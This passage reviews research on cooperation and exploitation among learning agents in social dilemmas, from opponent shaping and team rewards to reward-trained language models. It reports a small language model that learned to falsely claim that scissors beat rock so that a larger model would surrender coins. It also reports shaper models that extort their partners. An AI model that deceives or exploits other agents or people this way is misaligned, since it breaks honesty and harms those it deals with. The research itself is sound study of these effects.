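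During training, each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a partner whose probabilities of cooperating after each outcome were random and fixed. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had. Weis and colleagues tried two training methods, a standard actor-critic method and one that approximates the embedded Bayesian agents of Meulemans and colleagues. With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other.

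Both agents collapsed into mutual defection when Weis and colleagues removed the random partners, and also when they told each agent who its partner was. This suggests that the agents cooperated because they had to work out from play what kind of partner they faced. To find out why that would help, Weis and colleagues reproduced the process in stages:

1. They trained an agent only against random partners. It learned to identify each partner during the game and move to the best response.
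2. They froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it by exploiting the way it adapted.
3. They trained two extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, first within games and then through changes to the weights.

Agents in the mixed group face all these pressures at once. Adapting to strangers leaves them open to extortion, and when two of them extort each other, both move towards cooperation. With the actor-critic method, pairs of extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into defection. Weis and colleagues argue that the approach could extend to large pretrained models, which also learn in context, but they tested only small networks playing the Prisoner's Dilemma.

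### An update rule found by training

Lee and colleagues used a computer search to find a shaping rule instead of designing one. Their method, DUOS, trains a network to act as the agent's learning algorithm. After each 20-round match, the network receives the moves and the agent's rewards and payoff table. It sets how much to raise or lower the agent's tendency to cooperate at the start of a match and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. It never receives the co-player's policy, payoffs or learning rule.

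Lee and colleagues trained this network over runs of 100 matches, each starting from a random policy, to maximise the agent's reward across the run. At first, 40 per cent of the training weight went to games against a copy of itself, 40 per cent to games against naive learners, and the rest to games against partners that nearly always cooperated or nearly always defected. They then trained agents to exploit the rule and added them to the training partners. In games between copies, both agents received credit for the pair's average reward, so DUOS's cooperation with copies is weaker evidence that cooperation can arise from self-interest alone.

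When DUOS played the Prisoner's Dilemma against a naive learner, both at first cooperated in about half the rounds. After 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4 per cent. Over the whole run, DUOS scored an average of 3.96 and the naive learner 0.90. If mutual defection gives each player 1, as in the standard version, the naive learner would have done better by always defecting. When DUOS played a copy of itself, both cooperated in 99.8 per cent of the final rounds.

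DUOS also had the highest average reward of nine methods in the Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, at 2.18 per round, although six of its eight opponents outscored it in their direct matches. This is possible because mutual cooperation, at 3 each, raises an average more than a narrow win at low payoffs. DUOS did less well in the Coin Game, where it came third of five. Its network learned to leave an ordinary policy-gradient update almost unchanged, so it did no noticeable shaping. Lee and colleagues think this is because the version for that game could only rescale the ordinary update.

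### More than two players

Most of these experiments involve two players, and each player's actions strongly affect the other's learning. In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) extended SHAPER to groups of three to five and tested it in four games. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains 1 by defecting and takes 2 from each of the others, so a defector in a group of five reduces the group's total payoff by 7.

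A single shaper among naive learners generally raised the group's total reward above that of a group made up only of naive learners. Its advantage shrank as the group grew and often disappeared in the larger groups. In every three-player game, the shaper also exploited the others, so the players shared the gain unequally.

When several shapers were present, the result depended on how many players had to cooperate:

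- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the total was highest when about a third of the players were shapers. When they were the majority, they exploited the remaining naive learners so heavily that the total fell.
- In Snowdrift, one player can clear the road for everyone. Adding shapers raised the total because they found it easier to leave the work to a naive learner.
- In a Stag Hunt and a commons game, a large share of the group must cooperate for anyone to benefit. Adding shapers did not raise the total, except that two shapers in a group of three managed to coordinate, with one cooperating and the other defecting.

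Group size alone does not explain these failures. In the commons game, three players had to cooperate in groups of both four and five. If everyone chooses at random, at least three cooperate 31 per cent of the time in a group of four and 50 per cent of the time in a group of five, so the game is easier for the larger group. Souly and colleagues also trained each group of shapers together and never mixed the groups, so the results don't cover play between shapers trained in different groups.

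### Measuring harm over a learning run

A shaper does much of its harm by changing what others learn, so testing its policy at one moment can miss that harm. Lee and colleagues replayed their Prisoner's Dilemma runs with DUOS frozen after the first match while the naive learner kept updating. The naive learner ended up cooperating in 14.1 per cent of rounds, compared with 92.9 per cent in the original runs, so in those runs it had learned to cooperate because DUOS kept changing its own policy.

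Freezing the co-player causes a different error. Suppose the extortioner from the earlier example has taught its partner always to cooperate, leaving the partner with a payoff of 1.91 per round. An observer replaces the extortioner with another policy, while the partner still always cooperates, and subtracts 1.91 from the partner's new payoff per round. A negative result means the partner was better off with the extortioner.

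| Replacement | Harm measured with the partner frozen | Harm measured after the partner relearns |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | −1.91 | −0.91 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Always cooperates | 1.09 | 3.09 |

A partner that can relearn will defect against a replacement that always defects or always cooperates. The frozen test does not account for this, so it overstates the extortioner's benefit compared with a constant defector and understates the extortioner's harm compared with a constant cooperator.

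To measure harm over whole learning runs, an observer would train two identical copies of an untrained co-player, one alongside the shaper and the other alongside a reference agent, with every agent updating as it normally does. The harm is the total reward of the copy paired with the reference agent minus that of the copy paired with the shaper. The observer would repeat this from many starting policies, because small early differences can lead to different equilibria.

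Lee and colleagues' tournament provides most of the data for this comparison. The naive learner averaged a reward of 0.90 a round with DUOS and 2.60 with a version of LOLA that estimates its co-player's policy. With LOLA as the reference, DUOS reduced the naive learner's reward by 1.70 a round, or 1,700 over the run's 1,000 rounds. With M-FOS as the reference, the reduction was only 0.18 a round. The naive learner's reward per round roughly halved between the start and end of the run, so a test that covered only the first few matches would have found less harm.

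Agents that learn in context complicate the test, because they keep adapting during a game even when their weights are frozen. An observer could run the comparison once with the co-player's weights frozen and its memory cleared between games, and once with the weights free to change. The first run would measure the harm from steering the co-player within a game, and the difference between the two would show how much harm training added.

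## Agents trained on other agents' rewards

An opponent shaper still maximises its own reward and cooperates only when doing so increases that reward. A designer can instead change the reward so that a co-player's gains and losses affect what the agent learns. The designer can give everyone the same team reward, add a preference for others' success or for equality, or let agents give each other some of their reward. These methods often produce cooperation among agents trained in the same way, but some leave the agents open to exploitation by a selfish partner.

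### One reward for the whole team

The simplest change is to reward every agent with the group's total. This makes cooperation dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the other agent cooperates, an agent gets 6 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the other agent defects, it gets 5 for cooperating and 2 for defecting.

The agents still have to find out which actions raised the total reward. Suppose two agents each cooperate half the time, so the total averages 4.5. If one defects while the other cooperates, the total is 5. A learner that compares each total with the average becomes more likely to defect, because 5 is above 4.5, even though the total would have been 6 if it had cooperated. Such errors average out over many rounds, but they slow learning, especially in large groups.

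Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call rewards of this kind "spurious". They also describe a "lazy agent" problem, in which one agent is active while the other does little (*Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks*, 2021). They trace both problems to agents seeing only part of their environment. The Prisoner's Dilemma suggests why an active teammate can make the lazy agent problem worse. Cooperating adds 3 to the total payoff if the partner defects but only 1 if the partner cooperates, so an agent with a cooperative partner gets a weaker learning signal.

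### Working out who earned the reward

Several methods deal with this by training agents centrally. During training, a shared component receives every agent's actions and often the full state of the environment. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations.

Sunehag and colleagues' value decomposition method (VDN), which was tested in SocialJax, treats the team's value as the sum of individual values. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, no set of individual values fits every total exactly. Two cooperators earn 6 in total, so each must be worth 3. A cooperator and a defector earn 5 in total, so the defector must be worth 2. Two defectors should then earn 4 in total, but they earn 2. If the agents try all combinations equally often, the closest fit is 3.25 for cooperating and 1.25 for defecting. The predicted totals are slightly wrong, but both agents still learn to cooperate.

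*QMIX* (2018) relaxes the requirement. A mixing network combines the individual values, and the total may depend on them in any way as long as raising one agent's value never lowers it. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) writes the condition as

team value = f(Q₁, Q₂, …), with ∂f/∂Qₐ ≥ 0 for every agent a.

The mixing network meets this condition by using only non-negative weights, which another network sets according to the state. QMIX can represent the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly. If cooperating is worth 1 and defecting 0, the mixing function only has to map a sum of 2 to 6, a sum of 1 to 5 and a sum of 0 to 2.

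QMIX cannot represent the Stag Hunt described earlier, where two stag hunters earn 8 in total, two hare hunters earn 6 and a mixed pair earns 4. Switching to stag raises the total if the partner hunts stag and lowers it if the partner hunts hare, but QMIX has to rank one action above the other regardless of what the partner does.

COMA, introduced in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017), leaves the team's value whole and gives each agent a different baseline. A central critic estimates the team's value Q for every combination of actions. An agent's advantage is

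Q(all actions taken) − average Q over this agent's possible actions,

where the average uses the agent's own action probabilities and holds everyone else's actions fixed. If both agents cooperate half the time and the partner has just cooperated, the baseline is (6 + 5)/2 = 5.5. Defecting now scores −0.5 instead of +0.5, and cooperating scores +0.5. If the partner has defected, the baseline is 3.5, so cooperating scores +1.5 and defecting −1.5.

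*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that COMA in effect estimates a difference reward with a learned critic instead of a model of the environment. COMA learned faster and performed better than other multi-agent actor-critic methods in StarCraft battles.

A team reward does not guarantee cooperation. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, tested QMIX in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which the player who names the lower number earns a bonus. QMIX failed to reach the highest combined payoff in all three. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, the temptation payoff is 4, and the combined payoff is 6 if both players cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does. Even adding one value per player can represent these totals, so the failure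 in that game must have come from exploration or some other part of training.

A team reward also doesn't favour an equal split between agents. In CleanUp-Lite, a two-agent version of Cleanup on a four-by-five grid, Morri and colleagues found that agents trained with QMIX earned a high total reward, but their shares were very unequal.

### Guilt and envy

An agent can keep its own reward and also lose some whenever rewards are unequal. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* applied this idea from behavioural economics to deep learners. For two agents, the altered reward is

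own reward − α · (how far the agent is behind) − β · (how far the agent is ahead).

The weight α is often called envy and β guilt. With more agents, the method averages the gaps over all co-players. In games like Cleanup, where rewards arrive at different times, it compares running totals in which older rewards count for less.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the formula leaves mutual cooperation at 3 and mutual defection at 1. An exploiter gets 5 − 5β and its victim gets −5α. Cooperation is the best reply to a cooperator if

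3 > 5 − 5β, or β > 0.4.

Against a defector, cooperating brings −5α and defecting brings 1, so defection is better whatever the weights. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium, and the game has become a Stag Hunt. With a guilt weight of 0.6 and no envy, cooperation is better only if the partner cooperates more than half the time. An envy weight of 1 raises this threshold to 86 per cent, because it lowers the reward for cooperating with a defector.

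*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* reports that inequity-averse agents failed to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3. The threshold helps explain this failure, because the experiments used a guilt weight of 0.05 and cooperation in a single round would have needed one above a third. At 0.05, exploiting a cooperator was worth −0.15, which is better than the −1 from mutual cooperation.

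In the 2018 experiments, guilt produced cooperation only when enough of the group had it, whereas a few envious agents could be enough. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents reached a high total reward, with two of them doing most of the cleaning. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* also reports that delaying the guilt penalty removed its benefit. The penalty therefore seems to work partly by giving an agent feedback on its harmful behaviour long before dirty water reduces its own supply of apples.

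Researchers can also evolve such preferences. Morri and colleagues describe 2019 work in which Wang and colleagues evolved internal rewards that encouraged altruism, and the agents then learned from the altered rewards. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) point out that evolved rewards change slowly, whereas an agent's policy changes throughout training.

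### When equal treatment misfires

Inequity aversion assumes that an agent with a higher reward has behaved more selfishly. Demir and colleagues tested what happens when some agents earn more for the same behaviour. In their example, one of two prisoners gets five extra years in every outcome because of a previous conviction. If both cooperate, the prisoner without the conviction gets −1 and the other gets −6. If the prisoner with the conviction defects while the other cooperates, they get −5 and −3 respectively. Defecting shrinks the gap from 5 to 2, so envy gives the prisoner with the conviction another reason to defect.

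Demir and colleagues found similar effects in a Harvest orchard with ten agents, five earning 0.5 per apple and five earning 1.5. Inequity aversion penalized the low earners so heavily that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. When another method rewarded agents for keeping their rewards close to the group's average, the low earners aimed their beams at the high earners, which narrowed the gap in rewards.

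Demir and colleagues' remedy is to rescale each agent's running total by its own lowest and highest values so far:

(current total − lowest total) / (highest total − lowest total).

For both prisoners, exploiting the other then scores 1, mutual cooperation 0.67, mutual defection 0.33 and being exploited 0. The gap under mutual cooperation disappears. The designer can also give more powerful agents a larger social weight, and estimates that agents pass on when they meet replace global information.

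The changes removed most of the perverse behaviour. In Harvest, low earners went back to collecting apples and no longer singled out high earners. In Coins, ordinary learners took coins of both colours and averaged a return of about zero, while agents with the revised guilt and envy penalties learned to take only coins of their own colour.

However, rescaling could treat lasting exploitation as a natural difference between agents. If others exploit an agent for the whole episode, its maximum is low, so even a poor result can look close to its best.

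### Combining altruism with fairness

Wei and colleagues reward agents both for others' success and for equality. For two agents, the altered reward is

(0.3 · own^ρ + 0.7 · other's^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where 0.3 is the weight they chose for an agent's own reward. At ρ = 1 this is a plain weighted average, and lower values of ρ favour equal rewards. Agents apply the formula to the total rewards that follow an action, so it looks ahead instead of comparing past earnings.

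Wei and colleagues used ρ = 0.6 in Harvest and 0.2 in Cleanup. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating with a defector is worth 2.76 at ρ = 0.6 and defecting against one is worth 1, so cooperation is dominant. At ρ = 0.2, cooperating with a defector is worth only 0.84, so mutual defection is an equilibrium again. A stronger preference for equality can also make an altruistic agent stop cooperating with a defector.

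The next table gives Wei and colleagues' results for pairs of agents in a version of Cleanup where half of all attempts to clean fail.

| What each agent learns from | Group reward per step | Equality | Runs in which both cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 of 10 |
| Average of both rewards | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 of 10 |
| Own reward with guilt and envy | 0.14 | 0.60 | 2 of 10 |
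| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 9 of 10 |

Pairs that shared an average reward cleaned almost as much as the altruistic and fair pairs, but one agent did all the work while the other ate nearly all the apples. Up to a point, making the agents more altruistic increased cleaning. When the agents put almost no weight on their own rewards, the apples and the work were divided very unevenly.

In Harvest, the combined method earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 for agents trained on an average reward, 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.43 for inequity-averse agents. These figures come from a single random seed. In groups of five, strengthening the preference for equality did not fully prevent overharvesting, which makes sense because agents can deplete the orchard and still share the apples equally.

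### Paying others to cooperate

Yang and colleagues' method, LIO, lets agents reward one another. Each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function, a network that decides how much to give each co-player for its latest action. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode and give each other rewards.
2. Each agent updates its policy using its own reward plus whatever it received.
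3. The agents play again with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to raise its own reward in the second episode, minus a cost for what it gave in the first.

LIO is a form of opponent shaping that works through transfers of reward instead of through the agent's moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cooperates must transfer just over 2 units of reward to its partner to make cooperation worthwhile for the partner. The partner's cooperation is worth 3 to the agent, so the agent still gains. Yang and colleagues proved that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in their version of the game, assuming exact gradients.

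LIO was also tested in the Escape Room, where an agent earns 10 for leaving through a door that opens only while another agent pulls a lever. An agent loses 1 for moving to the lever. Independent learners never solved the game. With two agents, LIO came close to the maximum total reward of 9. With three agents, two of which had to pull the lever, it came close to the maximum of 8. Agents that could give rewards through ordinary actions succeeded only sometimes, because a gift changes the recipient's behaviour only in later episodes.

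In small versions of Cleanup, one LIO agent cleaned while the other harvested almost all the apples and paid the cleaner. Their combined reward approached that of a single controller trained on the joint reward. But the payments did not always go to useful work. Late in training, the harvester also paid a test agent that fired the cleaning beam and missed, probably because the harvester's usual partner no longer missed.

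LIO's payments also have a fixed maximum, 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If someone multiplied the standard payoffs by ten, defecting on a cooperator would gain 20, more than any allowed payment could offset. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* found that LIO's cooperation broke down when payoffs were rescaled, and proposed a method called DRIVE whose payments adjust automatically.

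Under DRIVE, an agent that does at least as well as it expected tells its neighbours its reward. Each neighbour replies with its own recent average reward minus the reward it was told. The agent adds the lowest reply to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts its reply from its own reward. Suppose an agent repeatedly exploits a partner, earning 5 each time while the partner earns 0. The partner replies with 0 − 5 = −5, which leaves the exploiter with 0 and the partner with 5. After these adjustments, an agent earns more by cooperating than by defecting, whether its partner cooperates (3 rather than 0) or defects (5 rather than 1).

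The first defection after long cooperation has a smaller penalty because the partner's average is still about 3. The partner's reply is therefore −2, and the defector keeps about 3, roughly what it would have earned by cooperating. The full swap applies only once the partner's average has fallen.

The DRIVE experiments covered the Prisoner's Dilemma, Coins with two and four agents, and Harvest with twelve. DRIVE kept agents cooperating when rewards rose steadily, rose in steps or decayed during training. When rewards oscillated, cooperation dipped briefly as rewards fell close to zero, then recovered.

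### Cooperation without seeing others' rewards

All the methods described so far use other agents' rewards during training. Morri and colleagues' reciprocal Q-augmentation, or RQA, needs only their actions. The agent learns its own Q-function and a model that predicts how its co-player would respond to each action. It then chooses actions using

own value + weight · own value with the two players' actions swapped.

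The second term estimates the co-player's value as what the agent would earn in the co-player's place. With a weight of 1 and an accurate prediction, defecting on a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma is worth 5 + 0 = 5 and cooperating is worth 3 + 3 = 6. A team reward would give the same values, but here the agent has not seen the co-player's payoffs.

The agent also learns a hostile policy by subtracting the second term instead of adding it. It starts by cooperating and keeps a running total of how much less it gets from its partner's actions than it would expect from a cooperator's. When the total passes a threshold, the agent uses the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, then returns to cooperation. If one defection triggers the switch, the partner gains 2 at once but loses 2 in each round of punishment, so two rounds are enough to make defecting unprofitable when future rewards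 count almost fully.

Pairs of RQA agents reached the best total in all three of Morri and colleagues' matrix games. They also had the highest total in CleanUp-Lite and split it almost equally. Morri and colleagues tested only two-player games, where an agent always knows whom to punish.

### When a selfish agent joins

Cooperation between agents with the same altered reward does not show how they would treat a selfish learner, one that maximizes only its own reward, or how well they would do against it. The table shows where play in the Prisoner's Dilemma would settle if one partner were such a learner. Payoffs are per round and include payments.

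| How the first agent learns | First agent earns | Selfish agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 0 | 5 |
| Guilt and envy | 1 | 1 |
| Altruism and fairness, ρ = 0.6 | 0 | 5 |
| Altruism and fairness, ρ = 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| LIO | about 4 | about 1 |
| DRIVE, if the selfish agent ignores the messages | 1 | 1 |
| RQA, cooperative policy only | 0 | 5 |
| RQA with switching | 3 | 3 |

Agents that simply add their partner's reward to their own are easy to exploit. When Morri and colleagues paired a purely cooperative RQA agent with a selfish PPO agent, the RQA agent earned 0.7 a round and the PPO agent 3.7. With switching, the pair earned a combined 5.99 out of a possible 6, even when both were learning from scratch. Two PPO agents earned a combined 2.

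With LIO, the selfish partner gets exploited. If the LIO agent defects, giving its partner a reward just above 1 is enough to make the partner cooperate. The LIO agent then keeps nearly 4, and the partner ends up with little more than it would get from mutual defection. When Yang and colleagues paired an LIO agent with an ordinary policy-gradient learner, the LIO agent defected and the other cooperated. They acknowledge that the method does not prevent an agent from using incentives to exploit others.

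DRIVE depends on honest messages. A defector that never announces its reward receives no penalty, and false replies can penalise cooperators. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* argues that withholding messages brings no lasting advantage because the agent also gives up the benefits of the exchange. If every agent withholds messages, they all face the original dilemma again.

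Punishment can do more harm when cooperation is harder to recognise. In CleanUp-Lite, agents can stun each other for five steps. Over training, a switching RQA agent paired with a PPO agent attempted about 60,000 stuns, compared with 11,000 when RQA agents played each other. The PPO agent cleaned more, but the pair's total was 16, compared with 18 when a PPO agent was paired with a purely cooperative RQA agent and 14 for two PPO agents. Results varied enough between runs that the order of these totals could be due to chance.

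In larger groups, selfish agents can choose whom to exploit. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, put 16 learners in one population and let them choose partners for a Prisoner's Dilemma. In each population, eight agents had the same type of reward, and each of the other eight had a type that no other agent had. Agents with prosocial rewards generally earned less from the game than selfish or antisocial agents did.

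The lowest earners lost reward for defecting against any agent that had just cooperated. They learned to avoid this penalty by choosing partners that always defected, and those partners exploited them. When the exploited agents formed the majority, the most aggressive members of the population did especially well.

Tennant and colleagues also found that when most agents were rewarded for the pair's total payoff, overall cooperation rose to about 70 per cent, but the selfish agent's cooperation fell to about 10 per cent. Among agents rewarded only for equality, the selfish agent cooperated nearly 40 per cent of the time. These agents do best by matching their partner's move, which may give the partner some reason to cooperate. But they reached equality through mutual defection as often as through mutual cooperation, as the inequity-aversion formula would suggest.

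### Does the altered reward match the harm?

Each altered reward contains an implicit estimate of how an action affects others. An observer can calculate it as the value of the designer's addition under cooperation minus its value under defection. The table compares these estimates with the other player's true loss in the Prisoner's Dilemma, using a guilt weight of 0.6, an envy weight of 1, DRIVE's full swap and an RQA weight of 1.

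| Source of the estimate | Defecting on a cooperator | Defecting on a defector | What it needs from co-players |
|---|---|---|---|
| True loss | 3 | 4 | Rewards |
| Team reward | 3 | 4 | Rewards |
| Guilt and envy | 3 | −5 | Rewards |
| DRIVE | 5 | 5 | Rewards and honest replies |
| RQA | 3 | 4 | Actions |

In one case the guilt and envy terms match the true loss, but only because the guilt weight happens to be 0.6. Against a defector they have the wrong sign, because defecting closes the gap between the players even though the other player loses 4. A reward that leads two agents to cooperate can therefore still be useless as a measure of harm.

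RQA's estimate is exact here because both players have the same payoffs. Morri and colleagues also tested a game in which the first player's payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0 and the second's were 9, 7, −2 and −4. The agents still cooperated. If the first player defects on a cooperator, the second loses 11, but the first would estimate that loss at only 3 from its own payoffs. In the reverse case, the second player would estimate the first's loss at 11 when it is 3. The method needs only the correct order of the payoffs, but measuring harm also requires their sizes.

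The smallest effective payment in LIO equals what the recipient gives up by cooperating (2 or 1), not what the payer would lose if the recipient defected (3 or 4). If the payer bears the cost, its willingness to pay shows that the harm is at least as large as the payment. In LIO, however, the cost is used only to train the incentive function, not the policy that chooses the agent's moves.

Agents trained on each other's reported rewards can be misled by false reports. If an agent earned 5 but reported 0, a partner that earned 3 would incur no envy penalty, and its guilt penalty would lead it to give up reward to help the agent. In a simulation, an observer can check the reports against the recorded rewards. Outside a simulation, RQA avoids false reports by relying on actions, but it has no way to correct its guess about what others value.

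The estimate also covers only the agents whose rewards the designer included. If the two sellers in the price duopoly learned from their combined profit, the monopoly price would become dominant. A seller who charged it instead of the competitive price would raise their combined profit from 0.486 to 0.675 if the other seller charged the monopoly price, and from 0.446 to 0.486 if the other charged the competitive price. Guilt towards each other would also make the monopoly price the best reply to itself at any weight above about 0.12, well below the 0.4 needed in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each seller's altered reward would include the other's lost profit but not the 0.388 that their buyers lose.

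## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

Most learning agents start out behaving randomly in a social dilemma, but an agent built on a language model starts with habits learned from human text, which often include some tendency to cooperate. When researchers have trained small language models, each on its own reward, the models have usually ended up defecting. Other ways of training on reward have produced cooperation, and prompts and earlier training also affect how much a model cooperates. Low cooperation alone therefore does not show that reward training caused it.

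### From text to reward

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns every possible next token a probability that depends on the text so far, and these probabilities are the agent's policy. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of text (pretraining) and then to follow instructions. A researcher can have the model play a game by describing the game in a prompt and reading a move from the reply. The prompt is usually the model's only record of earlier rounds.

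Many studies test models that have had no training in the game itself. To find out what training on the game's rewards does, researchers have to use those rewards to change the model's weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, as fast becoming the standard method for this. GRPO is a policy-gradient method that does without a critic, which for a language model would be a second large network. It works like this:

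1. The model makes several complete attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets a reward.
2. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
3. The model's weights change so that tokens in attempts with positive advantages become more likely and tokens in the others less likely. The method gives no credit for changing a probability by more than a set proportion, which keeps updates small.
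4. A penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from a fixed reference copy.

Suppose GRPO is training a model that makes four attempts at one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a partner that cooperates. The model cooperates in two attempts, earning 3 each time, and defects in the other two, earning 5 each time. The average reward is 4 and the standard deviation is 1, so cooperating has an advantage of −1 and defecting has an advantage of +1. The model becomes more likely to defect. If it had cooperated in all four attempts, every reward would have equalled the average, every advantage would have been zero, and the rewards would not have changed the model. GRPO can therefore change a model's usual action only if the model sometimes tries a different one.

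Repeated games need a different comparison because the conversation soon differs between attempts. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) uses groups of games that share the same random events. An agent's advantage in a round is its total discounted reward from that round onwards, minus the average for the same round in the group's other games. If an agent earns 20 from round 3 onwards and the average in the other games is 14, its advantage in round 3 is 6. Every token the agent wrote in that round gets this advantage, whether the token was part of a message or a move.

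### What plain GRPO learns

Piche and colleagues used three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds:

- **The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma**, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt calls the moves A and B and never names the game, so that a model cannot simply recall what it has read about it.
- **Split No-Comm**, where the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both players know all the values. If they ask for more than there is, they share it in proportion to their requests.
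- **Trust-and-Split**, where the players divide ten coins. Each privately holds rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 and the other values it at 1. They exchange messages before asking for coins, and see each other's hands afterwards.

In Trust-and-Split, the total payoff is highest when the player with the losing hand asks for no coins. If that player asks for all ten instead, each player gets five coins, which raises its own payoff by 5 and lowers the other player's by 50. Each player holds the losing hand half the time, so a player that always does this raises its own average payoff by 2.5 a round and lowers the other's by 25, ten times as much.

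Piche and colleagues found that GRPO led to defection in all three games when each agent maximised its own reward. They tested models of 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other their hands honestly and then both asked for all the coins. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model's average reward started above the mutual-defection level and gradually fell to it. Two players choosing at random would also start above that level, so the decline does not by itself show that the models initially preferred to cooperate.

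Piche and colleagues also trained some agents on the sum of both players' rewards and others with Advantage Alignment, the shaping method that makes an agent help a co-player when their past play has gone well. These experiments used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from September 2024. The table gives average rewards per round, with the first agent's score first. In Trust-and-Split, the defectors are agents trained with plain GRPO and the cooperators are agents trained on summed rewards. In Split No-Comm, both types of agent follow fixed scripts, and the score for two cooperators is derived from the rules.

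| Pair | Trust-and-Split | Split No-Comm |
|---|---|---|
| Two defectors | 27.5, 27.5 | 82.5, 82.5 |
| Two cooperators | 49.9, 49.9 | 127.5, 127.5 |
| Cooperator and defector | 17.5, 50.6 | 68.3, 141.7 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6, 41.6 | 109.8, 109.8 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 44.9, 37.1 | 134.0, 102.7 |
| Advantage Alignment and defector | 26.2, 30.0 | 82.0, 86.5 |

Training agents on the sum of their rewards nearly doubled the score in Trust-and-Split, but left them open to exploitation, as team rewards do in simpler learners. Advantage Alignment agents lost little to defectors and mostly cooperated with each other. They also exploited unconditional cooperators, who earned 12.8 less against them in Trust-and-Split than with other unconditional cooperators.

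In the Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of Advantage Alignment agents averaged 2.96 across three training runs. When Piche and colleagues removed the shaping term, the average fell to 1. Against a constant defector, the trained agent lost the first round and then defected too.

The method is not reliable yet. In each of Trust-and-Split and Split No-Comm, two of the eight runs ended in defection. If the two failed runs in Trust-and-Split scored 27.5, the other six averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50. Piche and colleagues also tried Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model from another family, without adjusting the settings for it. All three runs broke down, and the agents produced malformed text.

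A small model trained on reward can also exploit a much larger one that isn't learning. Piche and colleagues trained the Qwen model against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B with its reasoning set to low. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to outscore the larger one. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and gave up its coins. The small model exploited GPT-5 nano in a similar way, though in a single training run. A new learner trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate instead.

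### Shaping another language model

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tests whether one language model can steer what another learns. The experiments use PPO to train Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from 2024. The ordinary learner updates its weights after every 20-round game. The model doing the steering, called the shaper, updates only after five games, so its reward covers several of its partner's updates. The shaper's prompt also includes a running count of how often each outcome has occurred.

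| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Ordinary learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the ordinary learner could have earned a payoff of at least 1 per round by always defecting, but the shaper taught it to keep cooperating for a payoff near zero. The shaper sharply reduced its own cooperation early in training, held it steady for a while, and then reduced it further. An ordinary learner that received a summary of past play did not get its opponent to do this, so the extra information alone does not explain the result.

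The same method helped both players in the Stag Hunt. Without a shaper, 90 per cent of runs ended with both players hunting hare. When one player was a shaper, both consistently hunted stag, because that outcome was best for both. Garcia Segura and colleagues then changed the Prisoner's Dilemma so that mutual cooperation gave the shaper its highest payoff, and every run reached mutual cooperation. Giving the shaper the sum of both payoffs did not have this effect, because cooperating was then the shaper's best choice even when its partner defected.

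These agents could reply only with a single token, so the experiments leave out persuasion, threats and promises. The final scores come from policies that had stopped learning, so they do not show whether the exploited partner would eventually have learned to resist.

### Reading players and steering votes

In social deduction games such as Werewolf and Avalon, players with secret roles talk, accuse each other and vote. These games are not social dilemmas, because one side's win is the other's loss, but they show how reward training affects an agent's use of language. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5-7B, in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026).

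Rewarding an agent only for winning did not work reliably. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 and ended at about 0.38. A win depends on many messages and on everyone else's votes, so the reward gives the agent little information about which of its messages helped.

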